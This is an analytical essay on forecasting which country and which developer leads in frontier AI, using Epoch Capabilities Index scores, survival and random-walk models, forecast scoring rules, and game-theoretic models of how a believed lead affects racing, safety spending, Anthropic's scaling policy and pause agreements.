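Forecasting platforms could supply many more forecasts of this kind. The best-known questions on one such platform, Metaculus, are about when a general AI will first exist, not who will build it, so a forecaster could do well on them while being badly wrong about the lead. A useful question about the lead would be, for example, whether a Chinese model will have the highest ECI score on the last day of 2027, with a rule for how to resolve a tie.

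Most public statements contain nothing like this. Of the seven in the table of speakers, none gave a probability and only one gave a definite period. Five came from the same man, and people remember all seven partly because they were striking. They show that well-informed people were wrong in both directions within two years, but we can't use them to calculate how often forecasters overrate or underrate the American lead.

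### "Hopeless" to compete with OpenAI

The best-known statement about a lead between companies is also much weaker in context. In June 2023, at an event in Delhi, an investor asked Altman whether three very good engineers in India with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, but that it was their job to try anyway. The first half of his answer spread worldwide, and days later Altman complained that people had taken it out of context, because the question had been about a budget of $10 million.

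He returned to Delhi in February 2025, weeks after R1's release, and said that he had been speaking about a particular time. He thought that keeping up with the frontier was still expensive, but that developers had since learned a great deal about making small, capable models, and that India should take part.

Altman was probably right on the question he was asked. Three engineers with $10 million could not have bought DeepSeek's chips or paid for the research that came before the final run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is well under $10 million, but it leaves out both of those costs.

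The broader claim, that nobody could catch OpenAI, failed within about two years. Elon Musk announced a new company, xAI, a month after the Delhi event. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 146.8, although the difference is well within the margin of error. OpenAI moved ahead again four weeks later with GPT-5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for R1.

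## How to put a lead into an AI timeline forecast

To include a lead in a timeline, a forecaster needs a definite question about the lead, a record of how often similar leads have ended, and a date for the milestone. The worked example is the American lead over China on the ECI. The scores come from Epoch AI, but several of the other numbers are guesses and are labelled as such. Readers should replace the guesses with their own.

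### Defining the lead

"America will stay ahead in AI" could mean that an American model will have the highest ECI score on 30 November 2028, or that no Chinese model will take first place at any time before then. The second is harder to satisfy, because it would be false if America lost the lead in 2027 and regained it in 2028, while the first would still be true. A forecaster should choose one before looking at any data.

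Forecasters also have to specify in the question a measure on which the supposed leader is ahead. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's best model second on its index, so the question "will OpenAI keep its lead?" has a false premise if the lead is measured on that index.

### Counting lead changes

Epoch AI published a full set of scores as of 1 September 2026. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to that date, the leading model changed 17 times but the leading developer only nine:

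| Developer in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
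| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

The leading country never changed. The best Chinese model on 1 September was Kimi K3 with 157.3 points, about five below Claude Fable 5's 162.5.

The count of nine changes of developer depends on very small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, both well within the margin of error. If a new leader must win by at least one point, only six changes remain, and OpenAI's first lead lasts 464 days instead of 352. The count also changes when Epoch AI recalculates its scores. In an earlier edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5, which gives eight changes. That edition also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.2 Pro and just below GPT-5.3 Codex, which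 OpenAI released the same day as Opus 4.6. Counting Anthropic's lead of less than a day adds two changes, for a total of ten.

### From counts to probabilities

Nine changes in 3.47 years is a rate of 2.6 a year. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that a developer's lead survives a year unbroken is

e^(−2.6 × 1) = 7 percent

The chance that a model keeps first place for a year is under 1 percent if a forecaster counts all 17 changes of model, and 18 percent if the forecaster counts only the six that were larger than a point.

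The count should also start when the data start, not at the first change. Someone who starts in February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place, counts nine changes in 2.5 years and gets 3 percent for developers, but leaves out the earlier year in which nothing changed.

A constant hazard rate is also a poor description of these leads, because OpenAI's lasted much longer than its rivals' did. OpenAI lost the lead five times in 1,020 days at the top, which gives it about a 17 percent chance of keeping a lead for a year. Anthropic and Google lost it four times in only 247 days, so their chance is well under 1 percent. (With so few leads, these are rough figures.)

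The leader may well be the same company in a year, even if it loses the lead during that time. We can compare the leading developer on each day from March 2023 to September 2025 with the leader 365 days later. They were the same company 60 percent of the time. That company was always OpenAI, which had usually lost the lead and regained it in between. In the same table, the lead was unbroken only 7 percent of the time.

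For countries, zero changes in 3.47 years gives a rate of zero and a 100 percent chance that the American lead lasts forever, which nobody should believe. Two simple formulas give more sensible answers. Let *t* be the time the lead has lasted and *T* the further time it has to last. The first formula is

P(lead lasts *T* more years) = t / (t + T)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised this reasoning in 1993. It assumes that we are observing the lead at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose that the American lead has lasted 3.7 years, from GPT-4's release to late November 2026, although the scores used here confirm it only to 1 September. It will last at least two more years if its total life is at least 5.7 years, meaning at most 3.7/5.7 of that life has passed. The chance of that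 is 65 percent.

The second formula starts from a hazard rate that nobody knows. The forecaster gives every possible rate some weight, lowers the weight of high rates because 3.7 years have gone by without a change, and averages the chance of survival over what remains. The answer depends on the starting weights. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a standard set, which for this problem makes the weight of each rate proportional to one over its square root, so low rates count for more. The result is

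P(lead lasts *T* more years) = √(t / (t + T))

which is 81 percent. If all rates get equal weight at the start, the answer is t/(t + T) again. The two formulas therefore agree about the data and differ only in how plausible very low hazard rates seemed beforehand. After 3.7 years without a change, the average hazard rate is 27 percent a year with equal weights and about 14 percent with Jeffreys's. A single unbroken lead can't show which is better, so a forecaster should treat 65 to 81 percent as a range.

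The value of *t* is also debatable. Epoch AI's public index has no scores for models from before 2023, but America was probably ahead before then. Counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, makes *t* 6.5 years and raises the two answers to 76 and 87 percent.

These formulas are for cases with no lead changes to count. By 1 September, Anthropic had led for 84 days, and t/(t + T) would give it a 19 percent chance of leading for another year. The nine observed lead changes are much better evidence, and they imply a lower probability.

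### Choosing between reference classes

The obvious reference class for a question about America and China, countries, contains only one case. The American lead has lasted much longer than any developer's because the United States stays ahead as long as any of its developers is ahead of every Chinese developer. When Google passed OpenAI, for example, the United States kept its lead. A lead shared by several strong companies should last longer than one company's lead, so the nine changes of leading developer are weak evidence that the national lead will end soon.

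They are some evidence, though, because they show that a company a few points behind can take first place with one release. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by 2.8 points, and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, beat the record at the time by 6.6. The second jump is larger than the five-point gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5, so a comparable advance in China could end the American lead in a day.

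A forecaster could also use older national leads to estimate how long a lead will last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Japan led in memory chips for about 15. But people remember these cases because the leads ended, so the sample is biased. The cases are more useful for showing that a four-year-old national lead may end soon or last another decade.

### Adjusting for the size of the lead and for recent events

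Both survival formulas use only how long the lead has lasted. The size of the gap also matters, and forecasters can include it by treating the gap as a random walk, equally likely to grow or shrink each month. Suppose the gap starts at 5.2 points, the distance between Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of four points. Four is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the American lead on the ECI was about 3 points when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, nearly 9 a year later, and about 5 after Kimi K3. Over two years the standard deviation is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, which gives China about an 18 percent chance of being ahead at the end of that period.

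In a random walk, China has about a 36 percent chance of taking the lead at some point, twice its chance of leading on the final day, because a walk that has just reached zero is equally likely to finish on either side. America therefore has a 64 percent chance of an unbroken lead and an 82 percent chance of leading on the final day. These figures are close to the earlier 65 and 81 percent only by coincidence. The chance of an unbroken lead is 78 percent if the yearly standard deviation is three points, and 46 percent if it is six. If diffusion pulls the gap back toward a usual size, as in the catch-up model, a long lead is more likely than in the random walk.

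The next step is to adjust for forces that have changed. American chip controls have been in force for the whole 3.7 years, so the record already includes their effect, and adding a bonus for them would count them twice. The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips abroad are new and justify an adjustment, as does the possibility that American developers pause.

It is easiest to adjust the hazard rate. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 73 percent chance that the lead lasts two years, halfway between the two formulas, and expects the new restrictions to cut the hazard rate by a quarter. That raises the chance to 79 percent. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of an American pause, which would triple the remaining hazard. In that case the lead would have only a 49 percent chance of lasting, so the combined estimate is

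0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 49 = 73 percent

The two adjustments cancel out. A forecaster who considered only chips would have stopped at 79, and one who considered only pauses would have ended below 73.

The last adjustment is for measurement error and unreleased models. Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, the real gap between the models is probably between 1 and 9 points. Each country may also have stronger models that it hasn't released. If that adds an uncertainty of two points for each country (about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace), the range becomes −1 to 11 points, and the chance that China's best model is already ahead is about 8 percent. A forecaster who thinks American companies hold back more than Chinese ones should move the whole range up.

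This wider range belongs in a forecast of who has the most capable AI, including unreleased models. A forecast of published scores needs less widening, because an unreleased model affects the answer only if its developer releases it before the question closes.

### When a milestone arrives and who reaches it

A lead matters less for the first-arrival date than many people expect. Suppose the follower reaches the milestone half a year after the leader on average, and the difference between their dates has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75 years. Call the average difference *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*. Then

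P(follower arrives first) = Φ(−μ/σ) = Φ(−0.67) = 25 percent

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

The first-arrival date is the leader's date except when the follower gets there sooner. The average change is

μ · Φ(−μ/σ) − σ · φ(μ/σ) = 0.5 × 0.252 − 0.75 × 0.319 = −0.113 years

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The first arrival therefore comes about 1.4 months before the leader's average date. The same answer follows from simpler reasoning. When the follower wins, it wins by 5.4 months on average, and it wins a quarter of the time.

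| Follower's average delay | Standard deviation | Chance the follower is first | First arrival moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2% | about a day |
| 6 months | 9 months | 25% | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 37% | 4.6 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 9% | 0.4 months |
| None | 9 months | 50% | 3.6 months |

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates for the Automated Coder that differed by up to three years, so a month or two is small by comparison. Two people can therefore disagree completely about China and still give nearly the same date, and whoever is wrong about the lead may never find out from the date.

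The number of competitors matters more. Suppose four developers have the same expected date for reaching a milestone, and their actual dates vary independently around it with a standard deviation of six months. On average, the first will arrive about six months before the expected date. A forecaster who uses one company's estimated date for the whole field will therefore usually predict too late a date.

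The most common mistake in this calculation is probably to ignore setbacks that the competitors share, such as a chip shortage or an unexpectedly hard research problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each country's date a standard deviation of two years and treats the two dates as independent. The standard deviation of the difference is then 2.8 years, the follower's chance of being first rises to 43 percent, and first arrival moves nearly 11 months earlier. The difference would have a standard deviation of 0.75 years only if the two dates had a correlation of about 0.93. That is high but believable for countries that use similar methods and read each other's papers. Estimating the difference directly is safer than subtracting one uncertain date from another.

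A pause by the leader changes the average difference. If the leader in the example stops for a year and the follower's date doesn't move, the follower is ahead by half a year on average and arrives first 75 percent of the time. The pause delays first arrival by six months rather than 12. But the follower's date would probably move later, because it would have less to borrow from the leader. The effect of a pause on the timeline depends heavily on the catch-up time. In Gan's examples, that time ranged from 4.4 to 12 months for a follower six months behind.

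Finally, the calculation assumes the leader's date is fixed. If the leader works faster whenever the follower gets close, a smaller lead makes the leader's date earlier, and the timeline could shift by much more than 1.4 months.

To forecast who will lead when the milestone arrives, the forecaster has to average the lead's chances of surviving to each possible date, weighting each date by its probability. The date probabilities in the table are invented, and the last two columns use the two survival formulas with *t* set to 3.7 years.

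| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Lead survives, t/(t + T) | Lead survives, √(t/(t + T)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 79% | 89% |
| 2 years | 35% | 65% | 81% |
| 4 years | 25% | 48% | 69% |
| 8 years | 15% | 32% | 56% |
| **Average** | | **59%** | **76%** |

Someone who assumes a lasting lead fills both of these columns with 100 percent. The table also shows why forecasters with longer timelines should be less confident about who will win. Someone who expects the milestone in eight years and is sure that America will reach it first is relying on America's lead to last another eight years, which is more than twice as long as it has lasted so far.

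These figures should roughly agree with the first-arrival calculation. A 25 percent chance that the follower arrives first fits the second column, with its 24 percent chance that the lead has ended. A forecaster who prefers the first column should use a larger standard deviation or a smaller average delay. (The match need not be exact, since a country could lose the lead on an index, win it back, and still reach the milestone first.)

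### Updating on a surprising release

Kimi K3 is a good test of how much one release should change a forecast. Between January 2025 and May 2026, 11 Chinese models set a new national record on the ECI, from DeepSeek's R1 to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 9.6 points a year and predicts 153.2 for a record model released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about four points higher. This was a surprise because the earlier models had mostly stayed within a point or so of the line.

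The worst response to a new result such as Kimi K3's is to draw a new trend from the last two points. From Qwen3.7-Max to Kimi K3, China gained 3.8 points in 58 days, or 24 points a year, while the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At those rates China would take the lead in late January 2027. Refitting the whole Chinese trend with Kimi K3 included raises its pace only from 9.6 to 10.7 points a year, which is still slower than the American pace, so China doesn't overtake on that trend.

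Ignoring Kimi K3 would also be a mistake. A surprise is partly a real change and partly luck or measurement error, and the forecaster should move by the share that is probably real:

share = (variance of real changes) / (variance of real changes + variance of noise)

If real changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and noise has a standard deviation of 2 (again illustrative), real changes account for 2.25/6.25, or 36 percent, of the variance. The forecaster raises the Chinese line by about 1.5 points, or about two months of progress at the old pace, and barely changes its slope until more models come out.

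Two strong Chinese models followed within a month. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 2.8 points above the old line, and an updated version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 1.3 points above it. These results favour a partial update over either extreme. But neither model set a national record, so comparing them with a line through record models probably understates how much China had improved.

A model's first score can also change. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which was below all the recorded guesses. The later score of 157.3 falls within one guess of 157 to 158 and slightly above scaling01's guess of 156 to 157, so the apparent tendency to overrate the model mostly disappeared within seven weeks. The lag hardly changed, because both scores fall between those of the same two OpenAI models.

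A forecaster can decide in advance what would count as a surprise. Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent band for the score of the next model to set an overall record. For a release on 1 January 2027, the band runs from 166.2 to 176.4, with a central value of 170. A score of 174 would make headlines but still be consistent with the old trend. Even if the trend hasn't changed, one record model in ten should fall outside the band. At the recent rate of about seven record models a year, a forecaster would see a false alarm roughly every year and a half.

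### A question and how to score it

The whole exercise should end in a question that somebody else could resolve:

> Will a developer based in China have the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, among models released by 31 December 2027?

It needs a few rules:

- The person resolving it saves the published table on 31 January 2028 and uses only that edition.
- A model counts if people outside the company could use it by 31 December 2027, including through a paid service.
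- The country that the table lists for the developer decides where it is based, even if the model builds on another country's open-weight model.
- Scores count to one decimal place. If a Chinese and a non-Chinese model tie for first place, the answer is no.
- If the index no longer exists, the question is void.

The month's delay gives testers time to score models released in December. The rule about editions matters because Epoch AI says it fits all the scores together, so new results for other models can change a model's score. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Another edition had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8. A question about which company led that summer could have resolved either way, depending on the edition.

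From late November 2026, the question covers about 1.1 years. The two survival formulas give a 12 to 23 percent chance that the American lead breaks in that time. China also has to be ahead at the end, which is less likely than being ahead at some point, and the random walk with a standard deviation of four points gives an 11 percent chance of that. A forecaster with no other information might answer 10 percent.

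A 10 percent forecast that China will lead gets a Brier score of 0.01 if China doesn't lead and 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 10 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Reporting 30 percent to sound cautious raises the expected score to 0.13.

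Someone who assumes a lasting lead and answers 0 percent will score a perfect 0 if America still leads, slightly better than the careful forecaster, so one question can't show who has the better method. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily. If America still leads, the 10 percent forecaster would score 0.11 and the person who said 0 would score 0. If it doesn't, they would score 2.3 and infinity.

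A forecaster needs many questions whose answers don't all depend on the same event. If they ask the same question for 20 different months, a single Chinese breakthrough could decide most of the 20. They should instead mix questions about countries with questions about pairs of companies, other indices, and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. They should also compare each forecast with a simple rule, such as t/(t + T). If their forecasts don't beat that rule over many questions, the extra adjustments haven't helped.

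## What a believed lead does to racing and safety

Developers and governments decide how fast to go and how careful to be based partly on what they believe about their rivals. An estimate of a lead can therefore change the race even if it is wrong.

### Why a small lead makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

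A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s − Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is content to lose as long as the second number is at least as large as the first, and the most careful the leader can be without provoking it is

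s = Δ/e

or 1, if *Δ* is larger than *e*. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can afford to be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when the teams know less. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster for teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 2.

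| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because it helps teams judge when cutting precautions will help them win. A team that knows nothing might cut its precautions when it would have won or lost anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner can be careless if the top two are close, which happens more often. But the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only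 their own capability and 67 percent if they know both.

This is an awkward result for anyone who measures leads, since publishing the measurements moves a race toward the right-hand column.

### When the better side can lose

In that game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the other assumptions but let luck affect who wins, using the decisiveness parameter *m* introduced earlier in the discussion of guessing from inputs. As *m* grows without limit, their game approaches the earlier one. Both papers find that enmity reduces safety, that close rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, and that a race in which no side knows any capabilities, even its own, is at least as safe as one in which each side knows only its own.

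Studies of technology races disagree about whether it helps to reveal both sides' capabilities. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but rivals who learn they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the harm unless the race is very decisive. In their illustration, the harm becomes larger when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 6. At that value, a side that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by giving up 0.1 of safety. With *m* at 1, the same sacrifice raises it only to 52.5 percent, which is hardly worth the danger.

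It's unclear which kind of race AI is. Each model is largely an improvement on the one before, which suggests a high *m*. But developers have replaced one another at the top of the ECI so often that small leads can't have done much to determine the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and they were spending heavily and keeping secrets. This fits the prediction that sides take more risks as the route to success becomes clearer, but the United States' entry into the war is a simpler explanation that also fits.

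In the model's other extension, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then gets less protection from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. When both sides matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities, the safety level falls by up to 45 percent.

### Four beliefs and what happens if they are wrong

The formula for the leader's safety also shows how much harm a mistaken belief does. In this table, enmity is 0.5, "far" means a gap of 0.6, and "slightly" means a gap of 0.1. The last column assumes that the rival knows the true gap and thinks the other side knows it too.

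| A side believes it is | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster if it is right | But in truth it is | Chance of disaster then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 1 | 0% | slightly ahead | 90% |
| Slightly ahead | 0.2 | 80% | far ahead | 80% |
| Slightly behind | 0.1 | 80% | far ahead | 90% |
| Far behind | 0.5 or more | 0% | slightly behind | 80% |

If everyone had known the truth, the chance of disaster would have been 80 percent in the top and bottom rows and zero in the middle two. In this model, the harmful mistake is thinking a race is close when it isn't.

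A side that believes it is far ahead can slow down and be careful. If it is only slightly ahead, it loses to a follower that expected a close race and took almost no precautions. The result is much better if the follower notices that the leader has relaxed, because the follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.9, which leaves about a 10 percent chance of disaster.

A leader that believes it is slightly ahead hurries, as in the model by Harris and Vickers, because any caution might let its rival win. If the leader is really far ahead, it has taken an 80 percent risk to beat a rival that could not have won.

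A side that believes it is **slightly behind** cuts even more corners than the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American satellite programme, which President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then failed with a hurried attempt in December and succeeded less than two months later. They were right to believe they were slightly behind, but a side that believes this when it is actually far ahead runs the largest unnecessary risk in the table.

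Models disagree about what a side that is far behind will do. If it knows how far ahead the leader is, it gains nothing by cutting corners, and in the patent races described earlier it drops out. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a side that knows only that it is weak takes large risks, hoping that its rival is weak too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always goes at full speed.

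Followers can also find another way to compete. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had far more nuclear power than the Soviet Union. A year later the Soviets were putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think they did so partly to make up for their shortage of long-range ones. So telling a follower that it is far behind doesn't reliably make it compete less.

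### Szilárd, Ellsberg and the race that wasn't there

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried for years to keep the idea secret because he saw that it could lead to atomic bombs. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write the letter that warned President Roosevelt about them. Szilárd joined the American project because he believed that Germany was ahead or soon would be. By the summer of 1942 Germany had decided against a full effort to build a bomb.

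Daniel Ellsberg had opposed nuclear weapons since he was a schoolboy. In 1958 he went to work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, where his colleagues expected hundreds of Soviet missiles to threaten America's bombers within a few years. That first summer he worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had almost no such missiles, and he later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working so hard on an illusory threat.

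Both men believed that a dangerous rival was ahead, so they did something they would otherwise have opposed. It is harder to say how much sooner the weapons were built as a result. Some guess that the atomic bomb would have come as much as a decade later without the fear of Germany, and the large American missile force about five years later without the fear of a missile gap. But the United States was at war in the first case and had an armed rival in the second, so it had other reasons to build both.

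The usual defence is that acting on the fear was reasonable at the time. This is persuasive for the atomic bomb, because even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly justified a large project.

The defence justifies joining the American bomb project much better than it justifies staying. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard that Germany had no bomb project, and he left. He was the only scientist who left for that reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but the work went on. By then the project had its own budget and purpose, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

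Something similar happened with missiles. American analysts corrected their estimate in 1961, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 ICBMs. In the formal models, a side that learns the truth can immediately choose a new level of safety, but real programmes continue for years after people abandon the belief that started them. Checking the belief early is therefore much more valuable.

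### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use its lead to work on safety. If the follower needs a year to catch up, the leader could pause for most of a year, study its most capable model and improve its safeguards, and still be ahead when it starts again. People call this spending a lead. The leader in Armstrong and his co-authors' model does this, giving up speed for safety until the follower is just short of wanting to overtake.

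Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar policy for companies. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader advances some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, the two may pause together, depending on the danger. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race, and safety research can keep up with half that speed, pacing would lower that growth by 5 percentage points. Pacing is then better for both only if racing brings a disaster hazard of more than about 5 percent a year. When the hazard is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are possible, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

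Gan puts numbers on what a country could buy. In his scenario, an unrestrained race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If the leader alone pauses for the 12 months that the follower needs to catch up, and does safety research, the figure falls to 29 percent. Halving the rate at which knowledge leaks to the follower would allow a pause of 15 months and reduce the risk to 18 percent. (The high starting risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.)

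Those gains also depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries' AI ends as soon as either finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI to defend everyone. If the follower's AI remains just as dangerous after the leader has won, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent if the danger ends. People who want to use a lead to work on safety therefore need some idea of how the leader's safe AI would protect the world from the follower's unsafe one.

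If the leader uses its lead to slow down, the timing also matters. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most capable and the follower can catch up.

### Policies that depend on being ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes some safety measures depend on the company's lead. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep those risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do, but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do too or if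 it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (from the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company also fears that if it fell behind, it could no longer do safety research. Both arguments assume that Anthropic could not easily regain the position it would lose by pausing.

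The old policy also depended on what rivals did. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and from the second version on, the company could do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without similar protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. A critic commenting on the post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

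The new policy mainly changes what happens when nobody knows who is ahead. Anthropic previously needed evidence that a rival was close before it could relax, whereas now it has to do more only if it has a clear lead. Its lead over OpenAI on the ECI in September 2026 was too small to be clear. Anthropic can also see its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. It has a commercial reason to conclude that its lead isn't clear, because a clear lead would oblige it to adopt expensive protections.

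Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing, so rivals can't rely on it.

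Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, he argued for slowing AI down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In an essay that January, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. That gave a reason to think that the United States had time to slow down.

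He may be right about chips, given Epoch AI's projections for Huawei. A lead of several years in making chips makes the American lead in models more likely to last, but it doesn't allow the United States to pause model development for that long, because China might catch up within about a year.

### Why a lead at signing can't be relied on later

If both countries pause, the leader can keep its lead. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from an American pause alone, but two countries that trust each other can stay paused for much longer. The difficulty is that either could secretly resume.

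Gan models the choice with four values for each country: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that gets caught in time ends up in the race and receives 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance *q* of getting caught satisfies

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. Inspectors have to find the cheating before the follower catches up, because after that a response comes too late. The less time they have, the more monitoring they need.

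That time shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep adding chips. Neither country will give up more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating (2.5 minus 1.0).

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
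| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The loss from the agreement passes 1.5 after about 19 months, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up. From then on the agreement is no longer worthwhile, although the gap between the two countries' models is the same as on the day they signed. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

The number of months depends heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If restarting after a warning took two months, the agreement would shorten to 11 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. A promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with inspections to verify it, would make cooperation more valuable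 and extend the agreement to about 25 months.

The direction of the result is more robust than the dates, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. In this model, it would not hold if countries also froze their stocks of chips. The follower also might not gain much by cheating. In the same scenario, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to coerce a rival.

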